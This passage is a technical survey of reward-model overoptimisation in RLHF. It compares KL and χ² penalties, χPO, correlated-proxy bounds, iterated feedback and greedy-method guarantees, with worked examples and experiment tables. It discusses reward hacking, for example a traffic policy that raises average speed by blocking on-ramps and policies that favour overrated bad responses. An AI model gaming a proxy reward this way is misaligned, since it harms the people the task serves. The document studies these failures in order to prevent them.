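
The bound no longer depends on the chosen policy, only on the width of the error bars on the policy that the engineers want to match. R̂ may still be badly wrong about rare responses, but the chosen policy can't gain from those errors because the error bars there are wide.

If R̂ is an average of noisy labels, its typical error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of labels. The table shows the three-response example with a penalty of 1/√count, using the counts expected in 10,000 samples from D.

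| Response | Count | Penalty | Low estimate if R̂(bad) = 1.01 | Low estimate if R̂(bad) = 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| Ordinary | 8,990 | 0.011 | 0.489 | 0.489 |
| Bad | 10 | 0.316 | 0.694 | 1.374 |

When R̂ scores the bad response 1.01, the pessimistic policy gives the good response and has regret 0. At a score of 1.69, the policy gives the bad response and has regret 1. It switches at a score of about 1.28.

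The guarantee applies to neither case, because the errors of 1.01 and 1.69 are both larger than the penalty of 0.316. Pessimism worked in the first case because it only had to overturn a lead of 0.01. All the penalties would have to be 5.3 times as large to cover an error of 1.69. The low estimates would then be 0.83, 0.44 and 0, and the policy would give the good response.

A count-based penalty allows for noise in the labels. Ten labels between 0 and 1 can't average 1.69, so a score that high must come from the reward model generalising wrongly from other responses. The number of labels doesn't bound this kind of error.

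### Low error with linear rewards, and a policy that fails anyway

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) derive error bars for a reward model that generalises between responses. They assume that the true reward is θ*·φ(s, a), where φ is a known list of d features and θ* is an unknown list of weights. In a language model, φ could be the representation that feeds the last layer, with the earlier layers held fixed. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ of θ*.

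For each comparison, let x be the difference between the features of the two responses, so that θ·x is the predicted gap in reward. Zhu and colleagues measure the error of θ̂ in a norm weighted by the data:

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² = average over the comparisons of [(θ̂ − θ*)·x]²

This is the mean squared error of the predicted gaps on the pairs that annotators compared. With high probability, its square root is at most a constant times √(d/n) for n comparisons. The constant grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, because annotators nearly always choose a response that is far better than the other, which makes it hard to estimate the size of the gap from their choices.

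The reward model converges on the training distribution, but a policy that is greedy for it can still fail. The paper shows this with an example that has four possible responses and true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1, 1, 0 | −0.9 |
| a₂ | 1, 0, 0 | −1 |
| a₃ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 |

Annotators compare a₁ with a₂ n − 1 times and a₂ with a₃ once. The best response, a₄, never appears. Only the comparison between a₂ and a₃ gives information about the first weight. Since a₃ is better than a₂ by 1, the annotator prefers a₃ with probability 73%. In the other 27% of cases, the estimate of the first weight is positive, although the true value is −1. Then a₁ scores higher than a₄, and a₂ scores higher than a₃, so the greedy policy picks a₁ or a₂, which are each worse than a₄ by at least 1.

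For large n, the expected shortfall is therefore at least 0.27. The theorem's lower bound is 0.1 for every n above 1, although the written proof assumes n above 500. The data-weighted error still goes to zero as n grows. With 10,000 comparisons, the first weight is wrong by about 2.4, but this adds only about 0.0006 to the mean squared error. The example depends on n because the informative pair always makes up one comparison in n. If its share were fixed, more data would eventually correct the estimate.

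The pessimistic version keeps every list of weights within the error bound of θ̂ and rates a policy by the lowest expected reward that any of them gives it. This amounts to subtracting a penalty, which is large when the policy's average features point in a direction where the compared pairs seldom differed. In the example, the penalty for a₁ and a₂ stays about the same as n grows, because only one comparison in the data bears on their first feature. The penalty for a₄ shrinks like 1/√n even though no annotator has seen a₄, because its only non-zero feature is the one that separates a₁ from a₂, and the weight on that feature can be estimated very well from the data.

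Comparisons give information only about differences in reward, so the method first subtracts a fixed reference vector from every feature vector. Without this step, a feature that every response shares would have an unlimited error bar even though it can't affect the choice. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

The pessimistic policy's shortfall is provably at most a constant times √(d/n), multiplied by a measure of how well the data cover the features of π*. A matching lower bound shows that no method can guarantee a rate more than a constant factor better over all problems with a given level of coverage.

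The method needs fixed features, but a neural network's features change as it trains. Zhu and colleagues point to a practical substitute, which is to penalize the policy for moving away from the original one, as InstructGPT did. They regard their analysis as a justification for such penalties. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that the usual penalty, the KL divergence, is too weak for this purpose.

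### Replacing KL with χ²

A penalty can stand in for error bars if it grows at least as fast as the possible error. Suppose that π̂ maximises Ĵ(π) − λ·C(π), which is the same as penalising the χ² divergence. The shortfall then satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ η·√C(π*) + λ·C(π*) + [η·√C(π̂) − λ·C(π̂)]

The bracket contains everything that depends on the chosen policy. It is a parabola in √C(π̂), so it never exceeds η²/(4λ), whatever the policy does. Choosing λ = η/(2√C(π*)) makes the whole bound

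J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2η·√C(π*)

With a KL penalty, the bracketed term would be η·√C(π̂) − λ·KL. The KL divergence is at most log C(π̂), so the error term η·√C(π̂) can exceed the penalty by any amount as C(π̂) grows.

The earlier policy that gives the bad response 90% of the time illustrates the difference. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 6, and its χ² divergence is about 809. If the reference policy gave the bad response once in a million draws instead of once in a thousand, the KL divergence would only double to about 12, while the χ² divergence would rise to about 810,000.

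Suppose again that R̂ scores the bad response 1.69. A KL penalty with λ = 0.1 then leaves a regret of 0.91. The best KL weight, about 0.23, still leaves 0.32, because a weight large enough to make the bad response rare also makes the policy give the ordinary one almost half the time. For the χ² penalty, the formula gives λ = 0.0085 and guarantees a regret of at most 0.34. The resulting policy gives the good response 95% of the time and the bad one 5%, so its actual regret is only 0.05.

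The χ² penalty also defeats the construction behind Theorem 6.1 of Fluri and colleagues, in which the test error needed for a failure vanishes as the bad response becomes rarer. A χ² penalty gives a response with reference probability p the new probability

π̂(a) = p · (R̂(a) − μ) / (2λ)

if its score is above a cut-off μ, and zero otherwise. To receive 90% of the probability, a response must score 1.8λ/p above the cut-off. If its true reward is no higher than the cut-off, this adds at least 1.8λ to the test error, however small p is. For λ = 0.005 that is 0.009, which engineers can imagine measuring, unlike 10^−468.

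### A one-line change to DPO

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* turns this penalty into a training method for language models called χPO. In DPO's implicit reward, χPO replaces log z, where z is the ratio of a response's probabilities under the new policy and the reference policy, with

z + log z

and otherwise trains on the comparisons as DPO does, apart from clipping very large differences in reward. The extra term corresponds to a χ² penalty. The logarithm stays because a pure χ² penalty can set probabilities to exactly zero, and the formula for reading a reward off a policy then breaks down.

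Suppose λ = 0.1 and training leaves the probability of response A unchanged. If response B's implicit reward is 1 higher than A's, then B's probability must have grown by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, under DPO, but only about 9 under χPO. Under DPO, the largest possible factor grows exponentially with the range of rewards divided by λ. Under χPO, it grows only in proportion to that ratio.

The main theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences between responses sampled from the reference policy. It also assumes bounded implicit rewards and a class of policies rich enough to contain the penalised optimum for the true reward. With a suitable λ, the shortfall relative to π* is then at most a constant times

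√(C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The coverage of the other candidates does not appear. As in the linear case, the constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The best λ depends on C(π*), which engineers don't know. A choice that ignores it still gives a guarantee, but with C(π*) in place of its square root.

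The experiments used a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation task. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives average win rates over three runs.

| λ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
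| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the noise. χPO's advantage appears when engineers train for too long or set the penalty too low. Comparing the methods at equal λ somewhat favors χPO, because it adds the χ² penalty to the KL penalty that DPO already has. At their best settings, χPO has a win rate of 56.5% and DPO 55.8%. So χPO loses much less performance at bad settings, which matters to engineers who can't measure the true reward, but these results don't show that its best performance is higher. Its win rate still fell to 48% after four passes with λ = 0.05.

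The guarantee also assumes that a single reward function fits the preferences. Annotators as a group may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no scores can fit that cycle. The natural target is then a policy that no other policy beats. The same paper proves that covering one such policy is not enough in this setting. It constructs two problems with good single-policy coverage that no number of comparisons lets an algorithm tell apart. Any algorithm therefore stays a fixed distance from the target in at least one of them.

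### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

The bounds so far use the size of the reward model's error. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires only that the proxy has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour. This weaker condition can also apply to hand-written rewards. The paper defines reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

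Let X and X̂ be the true and proxy rewards, rescaled so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then splits into two parts:

X̂ = ρ·X + √(1 − ρ²)·W

W has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy and is uncorrelated with X. Under a new policy π the average of W can rise, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to no more than √χ², where χ² is the divergence of π from the reference policy. Taking averages under π and rearranging gives their main theorem:

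E over π of X ≥ (1/ρ) · [E over π of X̂ − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)]

The left side is the improvement in true reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations. Engineers can't optimise it directly, but they can optimise the right side. A proxy with a higher correlation needs a smaller penalty.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen this bound. They treat the problem as a game in which an adversary, knowing the policy, picks the worst true reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy. They solve the adversary's problem exactly, and the worst case is

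ρ · E over π of X̂ − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − (E over π of X̂)²)

The penalty is smaller because some of the divergence raised the proxy reward, and only the rest can do harm. In the three-response example with R̂(bad) = 1.01, the correlation is 0.98. The table compares the two bounds for two policies in the original units.

| | Always good | Always bad |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in proxy reward | 0.449 | 0.459 |
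| χ² divergence | 9 | 999 |
| Lower bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | 0.36 | −0.56 |
| Exact worst case | 0.43 | −0.55 |
| Actual gain in true reward | 0.45 | −0.55 |

The proxy slightly favours the bad response, and both bounds clearly favour the good one.

Both bounds depend on ρ, which engineers can only estimate from a sample. If the sample contained no bad responses, the estimated correlation would be exactly 1, the penalty would disappear, and the policy would always give the bad response. A high estimated correlation, like a low test error, therefore doesn't rule out high regret.

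### States as well as actions

For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising changes in which states the policy reaches and which actions it takes there. The usual RLHF penalty compares only the probabilities of actions in each state, and small differences in these can add up over many steps. In their simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to cost. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy by the usual measure, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. They prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement. The two penalties are the same when a language model gives a single response, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

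To estimate the ratio of probabilities, they train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The table gives the median true reward over five runs in each of five environments. (Higher is better, and the proxy in the traffic task was average speed, which an unpenalised policy raised by blocking the on-ramps.)

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Gridworld |
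|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the reference policy. Whether the penalty applied to actions or states mattered most in the glucose and gridworld tasks. In RLHF, the χ² penalty beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the spread between KL runs. These figures also come from the best penalty weight for each method. Laidlaw and colleagues chose it using the true reward, which an engineer couldn't do outside a simulation.

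Liu and colleagues reran these environments and found that the second network had received too little training to recognise behaviour that the reference policy never showed, so the penalised policies still did some of it. Training that network for longer reduced the problem. Their own method had higher worst-case rewards, which it optimises, and a true reward comparable to the earlier method's. They add a variant for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and commuting time. It outputs the weights that would hurt the policy most, so designers can see which flaw in the proxy to fix. They have no principled way to choose ρ, and selected values between 0.3 and 0.9 by grid search.

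### Worst-case regret instead of worst-case reward

Protecting against the lowest possible reward can make a policy too cautious, because some rewards in the adversary's set are bad for every policy. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore minimise the worst-case regret, comparing the policy under each plausible reward with the best policy for that same reward.

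Their plausible rewards are those whose differences from R̂, added up over all responses to a prompt, come to at most a budget B. The worst-case shortfall for a single prompt then has a closed form:

B + max over a of [R̂(a) − B·π(a)] − E over π of R̂

The adversary uses its whole budget on one high-scoring response to which the policy gives too little probability. The best defence is to spread probability over the high-scoring responses. Training implements this as a bonus added to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rates each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. With this bonus, the highest gold reward during training was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for the version that optimises worst-case reward. The low result for that version supports the claim that worst-case reward is too cautious a target, at least with this set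 of plausible rewards.

This method hedges against errors without using coverage. In the three-response example with R̂(bad) = 1.01, a budget of 1.01 is just large enough to include the true reward. The method's optimal policy then gives the good response 49.5% of the time and the bad one 50.5%, so its regret is 0.505. A χ² penalty reduces the regret to 0.01 because it accounts for how rare the bad response is. As the budget grows, Wang and colleagues' policy approaches a uniform choice among all responses, nearly all of which are gibberish for a language model. In practice, the algorithm avoids that extreme because it works with responses sampled from the model.

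### The best covered policy

Under a single-policy guarantee, the learned policy performs nearly as well as any policy π* that the data cover well, but the data may not cover the best overall policy well.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* gives an example that shows why no algorithm can avoid this limit. A safe response has reward 0.5, and the reference policy gives it half the time. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. All other responses have reward 0. For large n, a dataset of n comparisons has about a 14% chance of containing neither rare response, in which case no algorithm can tell from the data which of the two is good. Each rare response has a coverage coefficient of 2n, so the guarantee gives no useful bound for either. The safe response has a coefficient of 2, and χPO's shortfall relative to it shrinks like 1/√n.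 With a small λ, DPO can put much of its probability on the wrong rare response. A larger λ would help here, but the paper constructs a harder example in which no value of λ works.

The reference policy always has a coefficient of 1, so with the χ² penalty and a suitable λ, the trained policy can be worse than it by at most 2η. A small root mean squared error on D therefore limits the damage from optimisation, even if R̂ is wrong in the worst possible places. This does not guarantee low regret, because the reference policy may itself be far from the best.

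The improvement that can be guaranteed depends on how far π* is from the reference policy. A policy that always gives the same 100-token answer may have an extremely large coefficient, even if the answer is excellent. Best-of-n sampling is a more realistic comparison. If no two scores are equal, its coefficient is n²/(2n − 1), or about 50 for n = 100. A χ²-penalised policy can then come within 2η·√50, or about 14η, of what best-of-100 would achieve with the true reward. If η is 1% of the range of R, the shortfall is at most 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. For best-of-10,000, the limit is 1.4, which is larger than the whole scale and so guarantees nothing.

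The penalty also keeps the policy away from rare responses that really are better. Without more data, engineers can't distinguish these from responses that R̂ overrates, so reaching them safely requires new labels for behaviour that the reference policy seldom shows.

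## Does fresh feedback during training close the gap?

The most direct way to get labels for behaviour that the reference policy seldom shows is to label what the trained policy does. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe the procedure, iterated RLHF, as a loop:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy.
2. Ask annotators which response in each pair is better.
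3. Refit the reward model, with or without the comparisons from earlier rounds.
4. Train the policy on the new reward model, then go back to step 1.

The training distribution D therefore follows the policy instead of staying where the policy started.

### One overrated response, or many

In the three-response example, R̂ scores the bad response 1.01, and the unpenalised policy gives it every time. Comparing two of this policy's responses would reveal nothing, because they are identical. Suppose annotators instead compare 100 of its responses with 100 from the reference policy. R̂ predicts that the reference policy's response will win about 39 of these comparisons, but under the Bradley–Terry model it wins about 63. The difference is five standard deviations, so a reward model refitted to the old and new data will almost certainly score the bad response below the good one. The next policy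 then gives the good response. If annotators had compared 100 pairs from the reference policy alone, the bad response would have had only an 18% chance of appearing even once.

One round is enough because there is only one overrated response. Suppose there were 1,000, with slightly different scores, and a label for one gave no information about the others. Without a KL penalty, the policy would give only the highest-scoring response, so each round would correct one error and the loop would need 1,000 rounds. A KL penalty spreads the policy over several high-scoring responses. If it spread the policy evenly over all 1,000, annotators would need about 7,500 samples to see every one. A language model can have vastly more overrated responses than this, so the loop works only if each label also corrects the scores of similar responses. Experiments by Bukharin and colleagues suggest that this often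 happens, since their search for overrated responses failed after two rounds of retraining.

The loop is worse at correcting scores that are too low. If R̂ scores the good response 0.49, the policy always gives the ordinary one. New labels confirm that the ordinary response is worth 0.5, so the policy doesn't change and its regret stays at 0.5. Comparisons with the reference policy would fix this in this example, since a tenth of its responses are good, but they would rarely reveal a good response with a probability of one in a million. Some online methods therefore use optimism, which *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes as acting as if rewards were higher than estimated, within the limits of statistical uncertainty. These methods try uncertain responses in order to get labels for them, whereas pessimistic methods avoid such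 responses because no more labels are coming.

### Experiments with new labels

Wolf and colleagues trained a policy with 410 million parameters for four rounds, using a gold model to label responses to 1,000 instructions in each round. Overoptimisation shrank over the rounds, but a little remained after the fourth, and most versions of the method gained little after the third. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample, probably because the latest responses contain few of the mistakes that earlier rounds corrected. Restarting from the original fine-tuned policy in each round was the safest choice, because policies that started from a later point often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. With pooling, the fourth reward model had four times as many labels as the first, so the improvement doesn't show how much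 fresh labels would help if the total number of labels stayed the same.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) compares methods by the number of labels they use. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels in place of human annotators. The offline method was standard RLHF, with all comparisons drawn from the starting policy. The online method updated the policy and its learned reward model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the best online method matched the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000.

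This tenfold saving did not come from fresh feedback alone, because the best method also estimated how uncertain the reward model was and used this to choose which responses to compare. The projection that a million labels would be as effective as a billion extrapolates far beyond the 200,000 training prompts in the experiment.

Fresh labels alone did not keep training stable either. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier online algorithms improve for a while and then collapse. Their policy update changes the probability of a response in proportion to p − 1/2, where p is R̂'s predicted probability that the response beats the one it is paired with. Adding a small positive constant to p − 1/2 prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate.

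### Reweighting the old labels

New labels are slow and expensive to collect. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead refit the reward model to the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight of a comparison between responses a₁ and a₂ is

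w = [π(a₁ | s) · π(a₂ | s)] / [π_ref(a₁ | s) · π_ref(a₂ | s)]

The annotators' preferences cancel out of this ratio because they depend on the two responses and not on which policy wrote them. The weighted loss on the old data therefore has the same expected value as the ordinary loss on new data from π. Weighting is useful when the reward model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, because it shifts the model's accuracy toward the responses π now produces.

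Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which an action is a point in a square and the true reward has many peaks. The reward model is a network with only four hidden units. At first it ranks pairs of the policy's actions well, but its accuracy falls as the policy moves, and the true reward rises and then declines. Refitting with weights after every 200,000 samples makes R̂ more accurate near the current policy, and the policy gets close to the optimum in three iterations. The starting policy had a standard deviation of 0.84 in each direction and the edges were 1.5 from the centre, so the original data already covered most of the square, but the reward model was too small to fit all of it.

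Weights can't make up for missing data. In the three-response example, one policy gives the bad response 90% of the time, but in 10,000 comparisons from the reference policy, only about two are between the bad response and the good one. These two would get about 94% of the total weight on comparisons between different responses, and there is a 47% chance that at least one of their labels favours the bad response. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to the largest weight, so if that weight is ten times as large, keeping the same bound takes about a hundred times as much data.

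To reduce this variance, they raise the weights to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments. A weight of a million becomes 1.014, and a weight of 10^40 becomes 1.1. The table compares their method, with two refits, to standard reinforcement learning and DPO by their win rates against the datasets' own responses. The gold model that labelled the training data also judged these comparisons.

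| Task and model | Standard RL | DPO | Refitted reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 43.7% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 64.8% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 70.3% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 67.6% | 69.5% |

The method performs best in every row, but the weights may not be the main reason. Ackermann and colleagues also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a separate test with one run per method, standard training had a win rate of 59.6%, and changing the penalty alone raised it to 67.5%. Adding one refit raised it to 68.6%, and a second raised it to 71.7%. The penalty change accounts for about two thirds of the total gain. The first refit added only 1.1 points,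 which is less than the typical difference between runs.

### Guarantees for greedy methods

Two theoretical papers prove that simple feedback loops can have low regret without optimism or pessimism. The methods are greedy, meaning they use the fitted reward R̂ without adjusting it for uncertainty.

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study a loop that compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference policy in each round. It then refits R̂ to all the comparisons so far and moves to the penalised optimum for R̂. They assume that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the true reward is one of N candidate functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total shortfall over T rounds is then at most a constant times

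exp(1/λ) · d · log(NT/δ)

where d measures the complexity of the set of candidates. The total grows only logarithmically with T, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. (They also prove a bound of the same order for preferences that no reward function can describe.) For a fixed dataset that covers the reference policy, the number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of ε is proportional to 1/ε.

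The proof relies on the KL penalty keeping the policy within a fixed factor of the reference policy. As before, scores between 0 and 1 let the penalised optimum multiply a response's probability by at most exp(1/λ). The normalising sum Z(s) is also at most exp(1/λ), so no probability can shrink by more than that factor either:

exp(−1/λ) ≤ π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ≤ exp(1/λ)

The upper limit prevents the policy from concentrating on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The lower limit means the policy never stops sampling any response, so a good response with a low score can still get a label.

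Wu and colleagues also show that the penalised shortfall is at most 1/λ times the mean squared error of R̂ under a policy that obeys the same limits. If η is again the root mean squared error under the reference policy, the shortfall is therefore at most

(1/λ) · exp(1/λ) · η²

This bound is proportional to η², whereas the earlier coverage bounds were proportional to η, so the shortfall shrinks quickly as data accumulate.

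The difficulty is the exponential factor. The table applies this bound to the three-response example, with the bad response's score set to 1 to keep R̂ in the allowed range.

| λ | exp(1/λ) | Guaranteed limit on penalised shortfall | Actual penalised shortfall | Regret if R̂ = R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.003 | 0.0006 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 28 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 220 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
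| 0.05 | 490 million | 9.7 million | 0.009 | 0.00 |

Ackermann and colleagues used λ = 0.05, a default from earlier work. Even the factor of 490 million assumes a reward range of 1, which under the Bradley–Terry model means annotators prefer the best possible response to the worst only 73% of the time. If they preferred it 99.3% of the time, the range would be 5 and the factor would be exp(100), about 3 × 10^43. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. The actual shortfalls in the table are small, which shows how loose the bound can be. Their simulations had six actions and used λ = 1, where the factor is only 2.7.

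### Why the guarantees don't contradict the negative results

Wu and colleagues define regret by subtracting each policy's KL penalty from its return and comparing the learned policy with the best penalised policy. At λ = 1 in the three-response example, a policy could have zero regret by this definition and a regret of 0.42 by Fluri and colleagues' definition. When λ is small enough for the best penalised policy to have low regret by the second definition, the exponential factor makes the guarantee useless here. The assumption of bounded rewards also rules out the construction behind Theorem 6.1, in which R̂ gives very rare responses scores far above the range of R.

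Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, measures regret without the penalty. The training loop still uses a penalised policy to collect comparisons, but Kang evaluates only the response that R̂ scores highest. For the online loop, total expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the loop runs. For a fixed dataset from the reference policy, expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so reaching a regret of ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε). These results seem to conflict directly with the negative theorems, because an unpenalised optimal policy would also choose the response that R̂ scores highest.

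Kang assumes that the candidate reward functions form a compact set that includes the true reward, and that each candidate scores its best response to every prompt above all the others by at least a fixed margin. Any candidate that ranks a wrong response first then has an expected preference loss at least γ higher than the true reward's, for some γ > 0, and enough data will rule it out.

But γ can be tiny when the overrated response is rare. Suppose the only two candidates are the true reward R in the three-response example and the R̂ that scores the bad response 1.01. The two disagree noticeably only on comparisons that include the bad response, about one in 500, so γ is about 0.00025. The rate in Kang's theorem is proportional to γ², and the theorem guarantees an expected regret of 0.1 only after about 25 billion comparisons. A direct calculation for these two candidates shows that 37,000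 are enough. Both numbers grow without limit as the bad response becomes rarer.

Kang fixes the reward functions and the reference policy while the amount of data grows, so the test error eventually falls below the threshold in Theorem 3.1 of Fluri and colleagues. The negative results in that paper instead hold the test error fixed. For a language model, rare responses can make the amount of data Kang's guarantee requires infeasibly large.

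Kang's theorems don't show that fresh feedback is better than a fixed dataset either. The current policy might produce fewer informative comparisons than the reference policy, so the online proof divides γ by another factor. For pairwise comparisons, this factor is exp(4B/λ), where B is the largest absolute value of the reward after subtracting its average. With B = 0.5 and λ = 0.05, it is about 2 × 10^17.

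In Kang's simulation, regret fell almost to zero within 100 rounds. But the reference policy chose uniformly among six actions, so no action was rare. Kang also had to try 47 random problems to find one in which the best action led by at least 0.2 for every prompt.

### The limits of new labels

Even an efficient online method needs annotators during training. At 64 comparisons per update, training has to stop for labels about 310 times to collect 20,000 comparisons. Asghari and colleagues could do this quickly because a model supplied the labels. Sampling from the current policy also doesn't make rare prompts more common. If a policy fails on one prompt in 10,000, a run with 20,000 comparisons will include about two such prompts.

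A label also arrives only after the policy has acted. This matters little when an annotator reads a bad summary during training, but it matters a lot when an agent deletes someone's files. Theorems that bound total regret allow some bad actions before the reward model improves, and they don't treat irreversible actions differently. Kang's bound also leaves out the responses that the policy samples to collect feedback.

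Finally, new labels can't correct the reward model's mistakes if the annotators make them too. If annotators also rate a confident false answer highly, their labels will confirm the reward model's high score for it, and more rounds of feedback will make the policy give such answers more often. The experiments of Wolf, Asghari, Ackermann and their colleagues can't detect this problem, because in each of them the model that labelled the training data also judged the final policy.
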